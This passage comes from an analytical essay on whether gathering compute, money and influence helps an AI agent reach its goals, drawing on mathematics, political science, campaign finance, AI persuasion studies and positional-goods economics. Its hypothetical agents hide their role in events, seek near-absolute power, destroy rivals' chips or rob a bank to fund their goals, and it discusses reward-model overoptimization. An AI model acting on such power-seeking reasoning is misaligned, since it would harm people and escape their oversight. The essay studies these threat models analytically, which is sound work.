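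A less obvious failure occurs when the test passes some wrong answers. If it passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, 5,000 attempts produce about five right answers and 50 wrong ones that pass, so an answer that passes has a one in 11 chance of being right. With 50,000 attempts, about 50 right and 500 wrong answers pass, and the chance is the same. More compute cannot improve those odds unless it produces better attempts or a better test. Louis XV would have had the same problem if he had hired more healers.

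Tests that are easy to run also help during training, since reinforcement learning can reward a model for every answer that passes. This helps explain why compute has been so useful in mathematics. Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, checks each step of a proof written in its own formal language. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how it spares mathematicians much of their repeated checking by hand. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it had put its results entirely into Lean. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

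### The Riemann hypothesis, imagined and real

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine built to prove it might take over all of the Earth's resources to make more powerful computers. In Bostrom's version, which Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the machine turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

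The real proof took much less. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with internal Claude models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a timeline that starts on October 6, when OpenAI published an argument that Alpöge built on, and ends on November 16, four days before he announced the proof. Alpöge steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and by his account Claude far outpaced him near the end.

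Expert guidance seems to have mattered. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude and a set of OpenAI results from October, most of which came from a single prompt. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the proof also drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge and Claude therefore had a great deal of free input that no amount of computing would have replaced quickly.

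Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute the search used, as Grey Enlightenment complains in *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). But at about $10 billion a quarter, Anthropic's total compute spending over those six weeks would be about $5 billion, and the search can have used only part of that. Even the full $5 billion, though an enormous sum for one theorem, is a tiny fraction of the Earth's resources.

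Checking the proof took little compute by comparison, although the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Rubinstein repeated the main checks on his university's servers (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

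After such checks, Minsky's machine would gain almost nothing from more resources. His story is more plausible before the proof, when the machine doesn't know how much compute it will need. People judged this badly. Mowshowitz notes that just before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. A machine that believed them might have spent a decade gathering chips for a problem it could have solved within the year. Since a failed attempt uses up nothing but compute, a machine in that position should probably keep trying while it gathers more.

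The result is weaker evidence about an agent that starts with nothing, because Anthropic had spent years acquiring chips and training models before the search began.

Compute is less useful if the goal is for mathematicians to understand a proof. They must understand Anthropic's Riemann proof before the Clay Mathematics Institute will pay its prize, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Compute has helped with this, since a group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines within five days of the announcement. But the 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. People also have to read what the AI systems write, and more compute doesn't speed up their reading.

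### Goals that extra compute barely helps

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Williams considers the possibility that the skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so that models that solve the hardest mathematical problems still struggle to plan a wedding. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

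These views conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky's claim applies only to what can be tested, and many goals have only slow tests or none.

A medical trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years. If one candidate drug in ten works and a researcher tests them one at a time, finding one that works takes 50 years on average. If a model picks candidates so well that one in three works, the average falls to 15 years, but even a perfect model can't bring it below five. To go faster, the researcher needs a different test, such as a blood marker that predicts survival, and the result is then only as reliable as the marker. Epoch AI expects physical research to have advanced proportionally less than digital research by 2030, but adds that this will create strong incentives to overcome the physical bottlenecks.

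Sometimes the data an agent needs no longer exist. Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, and seven survive complete. A model could write a convincing replacement for a lost one, but unless a copy turns up, no amount of compute would be enough to check whether the words are right. Compute is much more useful for the charred scrolls of Herculaneum, because their ink is still there. Since 2023, researchers have used machine learning to read passages from X-ray scans of scrolls too fragile to open.

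Weather is also difficult because the atmosphere is *chaotic*, meaning that small errors in the starting measurements grow until they swamp the forecast. The pi agent avoids this problem because its starting point is exact. If errors double every two days, making the measurements ten times as accurate adds less than a week of useful forecast, and another tenfold improvement adds the same amount again. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at the smallest scales grow even faster, which would limit detailed forecasts however good the measurements are. Meteorologists often put that limit at around two weeks. More compute can improve the model of the atmosphere, but it can't supply missing measurements.

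Success is hard to define when planning a wedding. A model can draft 10,000 plans overnight, but the couple will read perhaps ten of them, and may not know what they want until they see it. An agent could train a second model to predict the couple's verdict and use it to choose a plan. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this approach on written answers, using a large model in place of human judges and training smaller models to imitate its scores. As they optimised the answers harder for a smaller model's scores, those scores kept rising. The large model's scores rose at first and then often fell, because the optimisation had begun to favour answers that the smaller model overrated. Past that point, spending more compute on the search would give the couple a worse plan.

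## How far influence carries over from one purpose to another

Money stays useful when its holder's goals change, as long as it can buy what the holder now wants, and a chip that ran one program can run another. Influence is harder to redirect. Suppose a transport minister is grateful to the forest agent for once helping her through a scandal. She can move a planned road away from the trees, but she can't stop villagers from cutting firewood, and her successor will owe the agent nothing. Political scientists have argued for half a century about whether most influence is this narrow.

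### Is there a currency of power?

Analysts of world politics have often tried to express a country's power as a single number. Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, published a formula in *World Power Assessment* (1975). He added scores for a country's size, economy and armed forces, then multiplied the total by a score for its strategy and will. The Soviet Union scored 67.5 and the United States 35.

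A single total for an actor's power is useful only if its parts can stand in for one another. The political scientist David Baldwin argues in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that they usually can't, because politics has no counterpart to money. The owner of an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory, but a country that can deter a nuclear attack can't exchange that ability for the leadership of the Third World. Baldwin therefore thinks a claim about power should specify its *domain* (whom the holder can influence) and its *scope* (what the holder can get them to do). He accepts that some resources work in more situations than others, and counts money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats among the most versatile.

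A resource can also be harmful in the wrong setting. Baldwin gives the example of a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatens voters with nuclear attack. So an agent that doesn't yet know its final goal can save money, but it can't store up political power in the same way, because power built up for one emergency can weaken its holder in another. For example, a country that hoards grain against seven years of famine may find it harder to refuse poor countries that ask for food.

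Baldwin explains defeats like the American one in Vietnam by saying that bombs and soldiers suit some purposes and not others. The loser, as he puts it, "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". His main target is the common explanation that the United States had enough power but lacked the skill or will to use it. An analyst can explain away any defeat this way and never have to admit to measuring power badly.

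Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, makes the best case for the other side, arguing that military power affects much more than wars. It *spills over* when the security it provides shapes other areas, as when American protection made it easier for old enemies in Western Europe to merge their markets. It also allows *linkage*, in which a state offers protection in return for concessions on other issues.

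American military protection helped the United States settle a currency dispute with West Germany. In 1967, when Washington was considering troop withdrawals, the head of the German central bank promised in writing not to exchange the bank's dollars for American gold. Protection did not give the United States the same influence over France, which exchanged large sums of dollars for gold in the mid-1960s even though the same alliance protected it.

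In a 1986 reply to his critics, Kenneth Waltz, the best-known realist theorist, conceded that power is less fungible than money. But he argued that it is highly fungible for strong states, which have a greater variety of capabilities, and only slightly fungible for weak ones. Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, answers that rich people can buy more than poor people, but not because each of their dollars is more fungible.

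Baldwin is right about the word, but a version of Waltz's point still holds. A state with a large army, a large market and many allies will usually have something that works, even if none of these can replace another. But it had to acquire each of them. If an agent has to gather each kind of influence separately, its success with one kind is weak evidence that it can pursue a goal that needs a different kind.

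Evidence on whether a resource built for one purpose brings success in another could show which side is right. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state threatened force to make another change its behaviour. Threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. So weapons that are good at deterring attack may add little to a demand for territory. However, Matthew Kroenig found in the same year that the side with the larger arsenal won more often in crises between nuclear powers. Neither result is decisive, because states choose which threats to make and nuclear states may make harder demands.

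Temporary seats on the United Nations Security Council offer a cleaner test, because countries take turns and the timing is partly arbitrary. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% on average while it held a seat, and fell back afterwards. Art can point out that a vote on war and peace brought in money, which is useful for almost any goal, while Baldwin can reply that the influence lasted only as long as the seat.

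Influence seems to carry over from one matter to another, but mostly through bargains with people who happen to want what the holder has, which is closer to barter than to buying with money. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, reports Art's further defence that leaders do form a rough sense of one another's strength. Guzzini replies that such estimates are conventions, which hold only as long as the leaders agree on them. A drawback of Baldwin's view, he adds, is that an analyst who builds every detail of a situation into the definition of a power resource can't predict much about any other situation.

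### Why influence is harder to move than money

What counts as a resource depends on the person being influenced. Guzzini describes a sentry who points a gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder is also a soldier, he may stop because soldiers obey sentries, whether or not there is a gun. If he came to the base hoping to die, the threat is useless, because shooting him would give him what he wants.

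Money also depends on other people, since a seller has to accept it, but a grocer rarely cares what a customer plans to do with the oranges. People who lend their support usually care what it is for. If the forest agent recruits 100,000 bird lovers and then asks them to campaign for a data centre, most will probably leave.

Influence often belongs to an office more than to the person who uses it. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had worked for a United States senator. Their revenue fell by 24% when the senator left office, although their knowledge of law and politics had not changed.

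A buyer who spends a dollar has a dollar less, but using influence can reduce it or increase it. A minister who returns a favour may feel no further obligation. An adviser who turns out to be right will find it easier to get a hearing next time. Someone who makes a threat loses least if nobody tests it, and a failed threat makes the next one less believable.

Finally, attempts to gain influence provoke resistance. When a lobby spends more, its opponents often raise more money too, whereas higher spending on oranges leads farmers to plant more trees. In Baldwin's example, a stockpile of arms deters one country but starts an arms race with another.

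### Turning money into influence

Researchers can test whether campaigning works by choosing voters at random to receive a visit, a phone call or a leaflet, then comparing them with voters who received nothing. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 such experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Contact long before election day changed some minds, but the effect faded before people voted. Contact worked better in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels don't decide most people's votes.

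Studies of total spending find small effects. Steven Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) compared House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so that differences in their personal appeal largely cancelled out. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's share of the vote by less than a third of a percentage point. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti's *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018) compared neighbouring counties in different television markets. When one presidential candidate's advantage in advertising grew by one standard deviation, the gap in vote shares moved by about half a point in that candidate's favour, which is enough to decide only a very close race.

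Money more reliably gets donors a meeting with officials. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, who were all campaign donors. The organisation chose at random which offices to tell about the donations. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told. The experiment didn't measure whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

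Lobbying seems to have only a small effect on policy decisions, but the stakes in those decisions are large. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington and found little relation between each side's resources and who won. Rich groups often had poorer allies, and in most cases policy didn't change. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang estimated that lobbying barely changed a policy's chance of passing, yet earned an average return of more than 130%.

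These results are consistent because the potential gains are so large. If $1 million of lobbying raises the chance of a $500 million tax break by half a percentage point, it brings in $2.5 million on average. An agent that wants money can make many such bets and grow rich. The forest agent needs one particular law, and raising the chance of that law by half a percentage point barely helps it.

### The AI industry in the 2026 elections

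American super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Those concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They form two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

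The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI, who ran in a Democratic House primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and he lost even though Public First spent about $15 million for him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so it is not obvious that Leading the Future gained much either. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

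In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. Given this opposition, the industry's support may have hurt Graham, which would be an example of Baldwin's point that assets can turn into liabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

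None of this shows how many votes the money moved. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats that night (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*), so Graham might have lost no matter who paid for her advertising. The industry also made few real attempts to sway results in November. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny summarises.

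The networks' results can't be added together either, because a win for one may not be a win for the others. When Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican in Colorado with help from Public First, the other AI super PACs probably didn't see it as a victory, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

Win rates are a poor measure of influence. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losers. Guzzini gives the same warning about politicians, who may win most of their battles only because they avoid the ones they expect to lose. Backing safe winners may still buy goodwill and meetings, which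 election results don't measure.

Fairshake also relied on fear. It claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, and other lawmakers could see the risk of opposing the crypto industry without Fairshake spending any more money. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that his win has significantly weakened the industry's influence over Congress.

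### Turning compute into influence

An agent with enough compute can produce any number of political arguments, but using a better model makes each one only slightly more persuasive. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 language models write messages on ten American political issues and showed them to nearly 26,000 people. Messages from the best models were barely more persuasive than those from models a tenth of the size or smaller.

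Conversation works better. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 issues. Models trained with ten times the compute shifted people's views by about 1.6 percentage points more. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both methods worked largely by getting the model to make more factual claims, but where they made it more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. If people find out, the persuader may have a harder time persuading the same audience again.

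Chatbots can also move opinions about real candidates. For *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots talk with people before the 2024 American presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects were around ten points. It would be unfair to compare these results with the zero effect that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact, because the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, nobody was arguing back, and a change of a few points on a scale seldom changes a vote.

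The main limit on persuasion is getting people to listen. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. Including the cost of getting people to listen, they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning is currently much easier to expand. Cheaper computing would reduce the cost of chatbots but wouldn't make more people want to talk to them.

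Covert campaigns face the same difficulty. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little notice.

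The more successful efforts drew credibility from an institute or a news outlet, while the comments relied only on their wording. That is a plausible explanation for the difference, but two campaigns without a control group can't establish it. An official denial also proves only that officials noticed a claim, and denying it may have spread it further.

### Would a far more capable agent escape these limits?

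The evidence so far comes from states, lobbies and campaigns that faced rivals of roughly their own ability. An agent far more capable than everyone else might not need a political currency, because it could quickly do the searching that makes barter slow for people. It could find out what each official, voter and landowner wants, and arrange a chain of favours that no human negotiator would have found. Its influence would then be close to what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls "flexible influence", even though each favour served only one purpose.

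Suppose an agent's plan needs the agreement of ten officials. If the agent has a 90% chance of persuading each one, independently of the others, it has only a 35% chance of persuading all ten. If the agent becomes more persuasive and each chance rises to 99%, its chance of persuading all ten rises to 90%. So a modest improvement at each step could make a large difference to a plan with many steps.

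This answer assumes that every official would accept some offer and judges each offer on their own. If one official refuses on principle, the agent has no chance of persuading all ten, however good it is with the other nine. If the officials discuss the offers with one another, a reputation for extraordinary persuasion may hurt the agent, because they will suspect any offer that looks too good. They might refuse to meet the agent, require one another's signatures, or have other AI systems examine its proposals.

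The limits would remain only if the agent's rivals could recognise what it was doing, act together in time, and still control something it needed. All three are doubtful if the agent is fast and hides its part in events. The Russian operation had only human operators, yet its Latin American staff apparently helped a campaign they didn't know existed.

The agent could also gain near-absolute power. Nobody could then refuse it, so the scope and domain of its influence would hardly matter. Tarsney points out that the argument for catastrophe depends on a further premise about what a superhuman agent would do with its abilities, for instance that it would probably succeed if it sought power, or would remove people who might threaten its power later. But until its own machines can do what people now do for it, the agent depends on miners, electricity companies and governments that can refuse.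 Someone who expects it to escape these limits by force must therefore assume either that it needs little help on the way or that those who help it don't understand what they are helping with.

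## Goods whose value depends on having more than others

Few agents are close to absolute power, and for some goals their rivals' resources matter as much as their own. Suppose one agent wants to compute as many digits of pi as it can, and another wants to hold the world record for digits computed. If every computer becomes ten times as fast, the first agent gets nearly ten times as many digits, but the second is no closer to the record because its competitors have faster computers too.

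The record agent wants a *positional good*, one whose value to its holder depends on having more of it than others or ranking above them. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His definition, which Donald Hirsch quotes in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, is broader. It covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or are spoiled by crowding, such as a quiet beach. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank 2005) uses the term only for goods that people judge mainly by comparison with what others have.

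Hirsch's definition combines two kinds of scarcity that affect an agent differently. First place in a race is scarce by definition, because only one runner can finish ahead of all the others, however rich the world becomes. A view over a particular bay is scarce only because the hillside has room for, say, ten houses. If an engineer found room for ten more, the first ten households could enjoy the view as much as before.

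An agent needs a high rank to get the view, even though the view is not positional in Frank's sense, because the houses go to the ten highest bidders. If everyone's income doubles, the same ten people will probably buy them at about twice the price. An owner with a secure title can then stop competing, whereas a champion has to defend first place against everyone who comes later, so no fixed amount of resources is sure to be enough. Likewise, a richer developer could outbid the forest agent for its plot before the sale, but the developer's wealth is much less of a threat afterwards.

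In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a book chapter, Hirsch argues that no amount of economic growth can satisfy desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions. He expects these desires to become more important as people get richer, so that extra output benefits them less and less. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, disputes this prediction. People with plenty of ordinary goods may well care more about getting ahead, but the price of doing so can also rise, which may discourage them more than their wealth encourages them.

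### How much do people care about rank?

Frank describes two choices. In the first, a person can live in a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000 square feet, or in a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. In the second, a person can have four weeks of holiday a year while others have six, or two weeks while others have one. Most people choose the four weeks, even though everyone else gets more.

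For *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, staff and faculty at the Harvard School of Public Health whether they would rather have more of something or have more than others. One choice was between earning $50,000 a year while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income, but only about a fifth would take two weeks of holiday instead of four in order to have more than others. Respondents cared most about rank when the choice concerned attractiveness or praise from a supervisor.

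In *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* (2007), Fredrik Carlsson, Olof Johansson-Stenman and Peter Martinsson found a similar pattern in a representative sample of Swedes. Income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were not.

All these answers concern imaginary worlds, so respondents had nothing at stake. Some may also have ignored the assurance about prices and worried that richer neighbours would outbid them for good houses, which is a sensible worry in real life but not a desire for rank itself. There is also some evidence from behaviour. Frank cites a study by David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite in which women whose sisters' husbands earned more than their own husbands were 16 to 25% more likely than other women to seek paid work. The families may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that people try to get more money when someone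 close to them has more.

The answers differ between goods partly because some goods are easier to see. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine that people compare their cars with other people's but don't do this with clothespins. Solnick suggested that competition matters too, since people are reluctant to pay for the schooling of children who will compete with their own.

Competition can make rank useful even to an agent that doesn't care about status. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank, 2008) gives the example of job candidates who buy expensive custom-tailored suits. A candidate may want only the job, but wearing a better suit than the others improves the chance of getting it. If every candidate buys an expensive suit, each has the same chance as before and less money.

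### A contest in which both sides can spend more

Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014), in *Strategically equivalent contests*, set out a standard model of such rivalry, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Two contestants spend *x* and *y* to win a prize worth *W*. Neither gets the money back, and the first contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total spending:

chance of winning = *x* / (*x* + *y*).

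Competition for these goods can work like a raffle with two buyers. If both spend the same amount, each has a 1/2 chance of winning. If one doubles its spending, its chance rises to 2/3. If the other then does the same, both are back at 1/2 and have spent twice as much.

In this model, both contestants stop spending when each has spent a quarter of the prize. The first contestant expects to gain *W* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*, and one more dollar raises its expected winnings by *W* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)². When both spend *x*, this increase equals *W*/(4*x*), which is more than a dollar until *x* reaches *W*/4. If the prize is $100,000, each contestant spends $25,000 and expects to gain $25,000. If they had spent a dollar each, they would have had the same chances and kept nearly all of their expected winnings of $50,000 each. But if one contestant spends only a dollar, the other can make victory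 almost certain by spending $300.

Adding contestants makes the prize less rewarding to compete for. With *n* of them, each spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize:

| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 5 | $16,000 | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |

In experiments, people spend even more than this. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reports that spending exceeded the model's prediction by a median of 72%. If two contestants overspent at that rate, each would expect to gain only $7,000. Sheremeta considers several explanations, including mistakes and the pleasure of winning. Overspending also rises with the number of contestants in the pooled results of 30 experiments, which Chowdhury and Marini (2024) revisit in *Overbidding and heterogeneous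 behavior in contest experiments*.

Contestants in the model stop spending at a quarter of the prize's value only because they have other uses for their money. The record agent has no other use for its resources, so if its chance of winning depended on its share of the spending, it would spend everything it had, as would any rival with the same goal. Each agent's chance would then equal its share of all the resources in the contest, so getting more resources would always help.

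Taking resources from a rival would help too. In the two-agent contest, halving the rival's spending raises an agent's chance from 1/2 to 2/3, as doubling its own would. The record agent would therefore gain even by destroying a rival's chips, while the pi agent has a reason to take another agent's chips only if it can use them or if that agent threatens its work.

Contestants can agree to limit the waste. Some sports leagues cap what teams spend on players, and some schools require uniforms. *Assume the Positional*, a comment on Frank's work, accepts that positional scarcity is real but argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste, and that Frank overstates the case for a government remedy. People can also choose another contest. A chess player who will never be world champion may be happy to be the best in the village. But an agent whose final goal is a place in one ranking can't switch,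 and has reason to break any agreement when it can get away with it.

### More songs, but not more listeners

AI has made songs very cheap to produce. The French streaming service Deezer was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and more than 50,000 a day by that November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports nearly 90,000 a day in October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

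Yet these AI tracks get only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the tracks got 2% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, genuine plays would make up about 0.3% of all streams.

The gap between uploads and streams exaggerates how badly AI songs do in open competition, because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations and they compete with decades of older music as well as the day's other uploads. Sound quality is probably not the main obstacle, since 97% of people in a survey commissioned by Deezer couldn't tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test.

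Cheap production greatly helps an agent that only wants a certain song to exist. It helps much less if the agent wants people to hear the song, because listeners have only so many hours. A musician who alone can release ten times as many songs may gain listeners, but if every musician does the same, the average song gets a tenth of the listening it had before.

Royalties can make this much like Tullock's contest. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of total streams (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). A fraudster who uses bots to play AI songs therefore takes royalties from other artists without attracting any listeners. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments. In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer also says it will remove AI tracks that nobody has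 streamed for six months.

### Papers that no longer show understanding

A research paper has value for everyone who uses its result, and it can also give its author an advantage over other candidates for a job. AI can produce more results without creating more jobs, and it can make papers a poor guide to who deserves those jobs.

Suppose an expert needs 10 weeks to write a good paper, a non-expert needs 100, and either would spend up to 50 weeks to get a publication. Only the expert will write one, so a paper is good evidence of expertise. If AI cuts the time to one week for both, both will write papers, and a paper will no longer be evidence of expertise.

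This has begun to happen in theoretical computer science. *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, says that authors can now use AI to make progress on important open problems, or even solve them, without understanding them or why anyone studies them. STOC received about 800 submissions each for 2025 and 2026. For 2027 it limited each author to five submissions, but the public list still contains 1,665 papers. If the conference accepts as many papers as before, the average submission's chance of acceptance will be about half what it was.

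The limit of five works like a league's spending cap. Another new rule requires a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare their slides, but a human author must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) notes that the video checks that at least one author understands the paper and also makes mass submission more work. An AI-generated video of the author could defeat the check, but for now it would cost too much. The post also raises the concern that the videos could disadvantage authors who aren't native English speakers.

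Hiring committees face the same problem. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) asks whether universities are now rewarding good prompting and access to more expensive AI models. He recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty. Under these, a committee would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but at most three from then on, and would test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before. A fourth new paper would then help only if it was better than one of the other three. Compute could still improve the three papers, but the candidate would have to show in the interview that they understood them.

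### More reason to gather, and less assurance that it pays

Rivalry gives an agent with a positional goal more reason to gather resources, because it has to keep up with its rivals and can't work out how much is enough from its own needs alone. But rivalry also weakens the case for gathering, because what the agent gathers may bring it no closer to its goal. Whether gathering helps depends on the alternative, which Sharadin says must be specified. Gathering helps the record agent a great deal compared with standing still while its rivals gather, but it may not help at all compared with a world in which nobody gathers.

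Formal results such as Tarsney's describe what a single agent would choose if it could have more resources. They can hold for every agent in a contest, so that each would take the extra resources even though all of them together would be no better off. Proving that each agent has reason to gather resources therefore does not show that gathering them will advance all the agents' goals.

The same thing can happen to agents whose goals are not positional, if they need an input in fixed supply. The pi agent doesn't care how many digits others have, but if every chip buyer's budget doubles this year, it will get about as many chips as before. The extra money still goes to the sellers, who may build more factories with it. But in a contest of effort, such as training for a race, the losers' effort may benefit nobody.

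Skill at gathering money or compute can still predict success in a positional contest, provided that these resources can affect the ranking. They can't do so when the prize is an honour that loses its value if bought. Only skill relative to rivals matters, so an agent that becomes 100 times better at earning gains no advantage if its competitors improve just as much.

Caring about rank also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose the largest holder of some resource wins everything, and an agent with 90 units has one last move against a rival with 100. It can take a gamble with a 20% chance of gaining 20 units and an 80% chance of losing everything. If the agent wants as many units as possible, it should refuse, because its expected holding would fall from 90 to 22. If it cares only about coming first, it should accept, because its chance of winning would rise from zero to 20%.

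## Goals that gaining or using resources defeats

An agent that wants to come first gets closer to its goal by gathering more resources than its rivals. For some other goals, gathering or spending resources does damage that the resources cannot repair. In the earlier formula, *a* × *b* × *c* − *d*, either the harm *d* is larger than everything the resources bring in, or *c* is negative and each further unit of input sets the agent back.

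### Means that the agent refuses to use

Suppose the forest agent could pay for its land by robbing a bank. If it cares only about trees, it will do so as long as the robbery is safe enough. If it also wants as few thefts as possible in the world, it will still rob one bank when the money would pay for guards who prevent five other robberies. But it might instead follow a rule never to steal, even if that means fewer trees or more thefts by other people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called such a rule a *side constraint*. It limits how the agent may pursue its goals, rather than adding another goal to weigh against them. Nozick left open whether such constraints may be broken to prevent a catastrophe.

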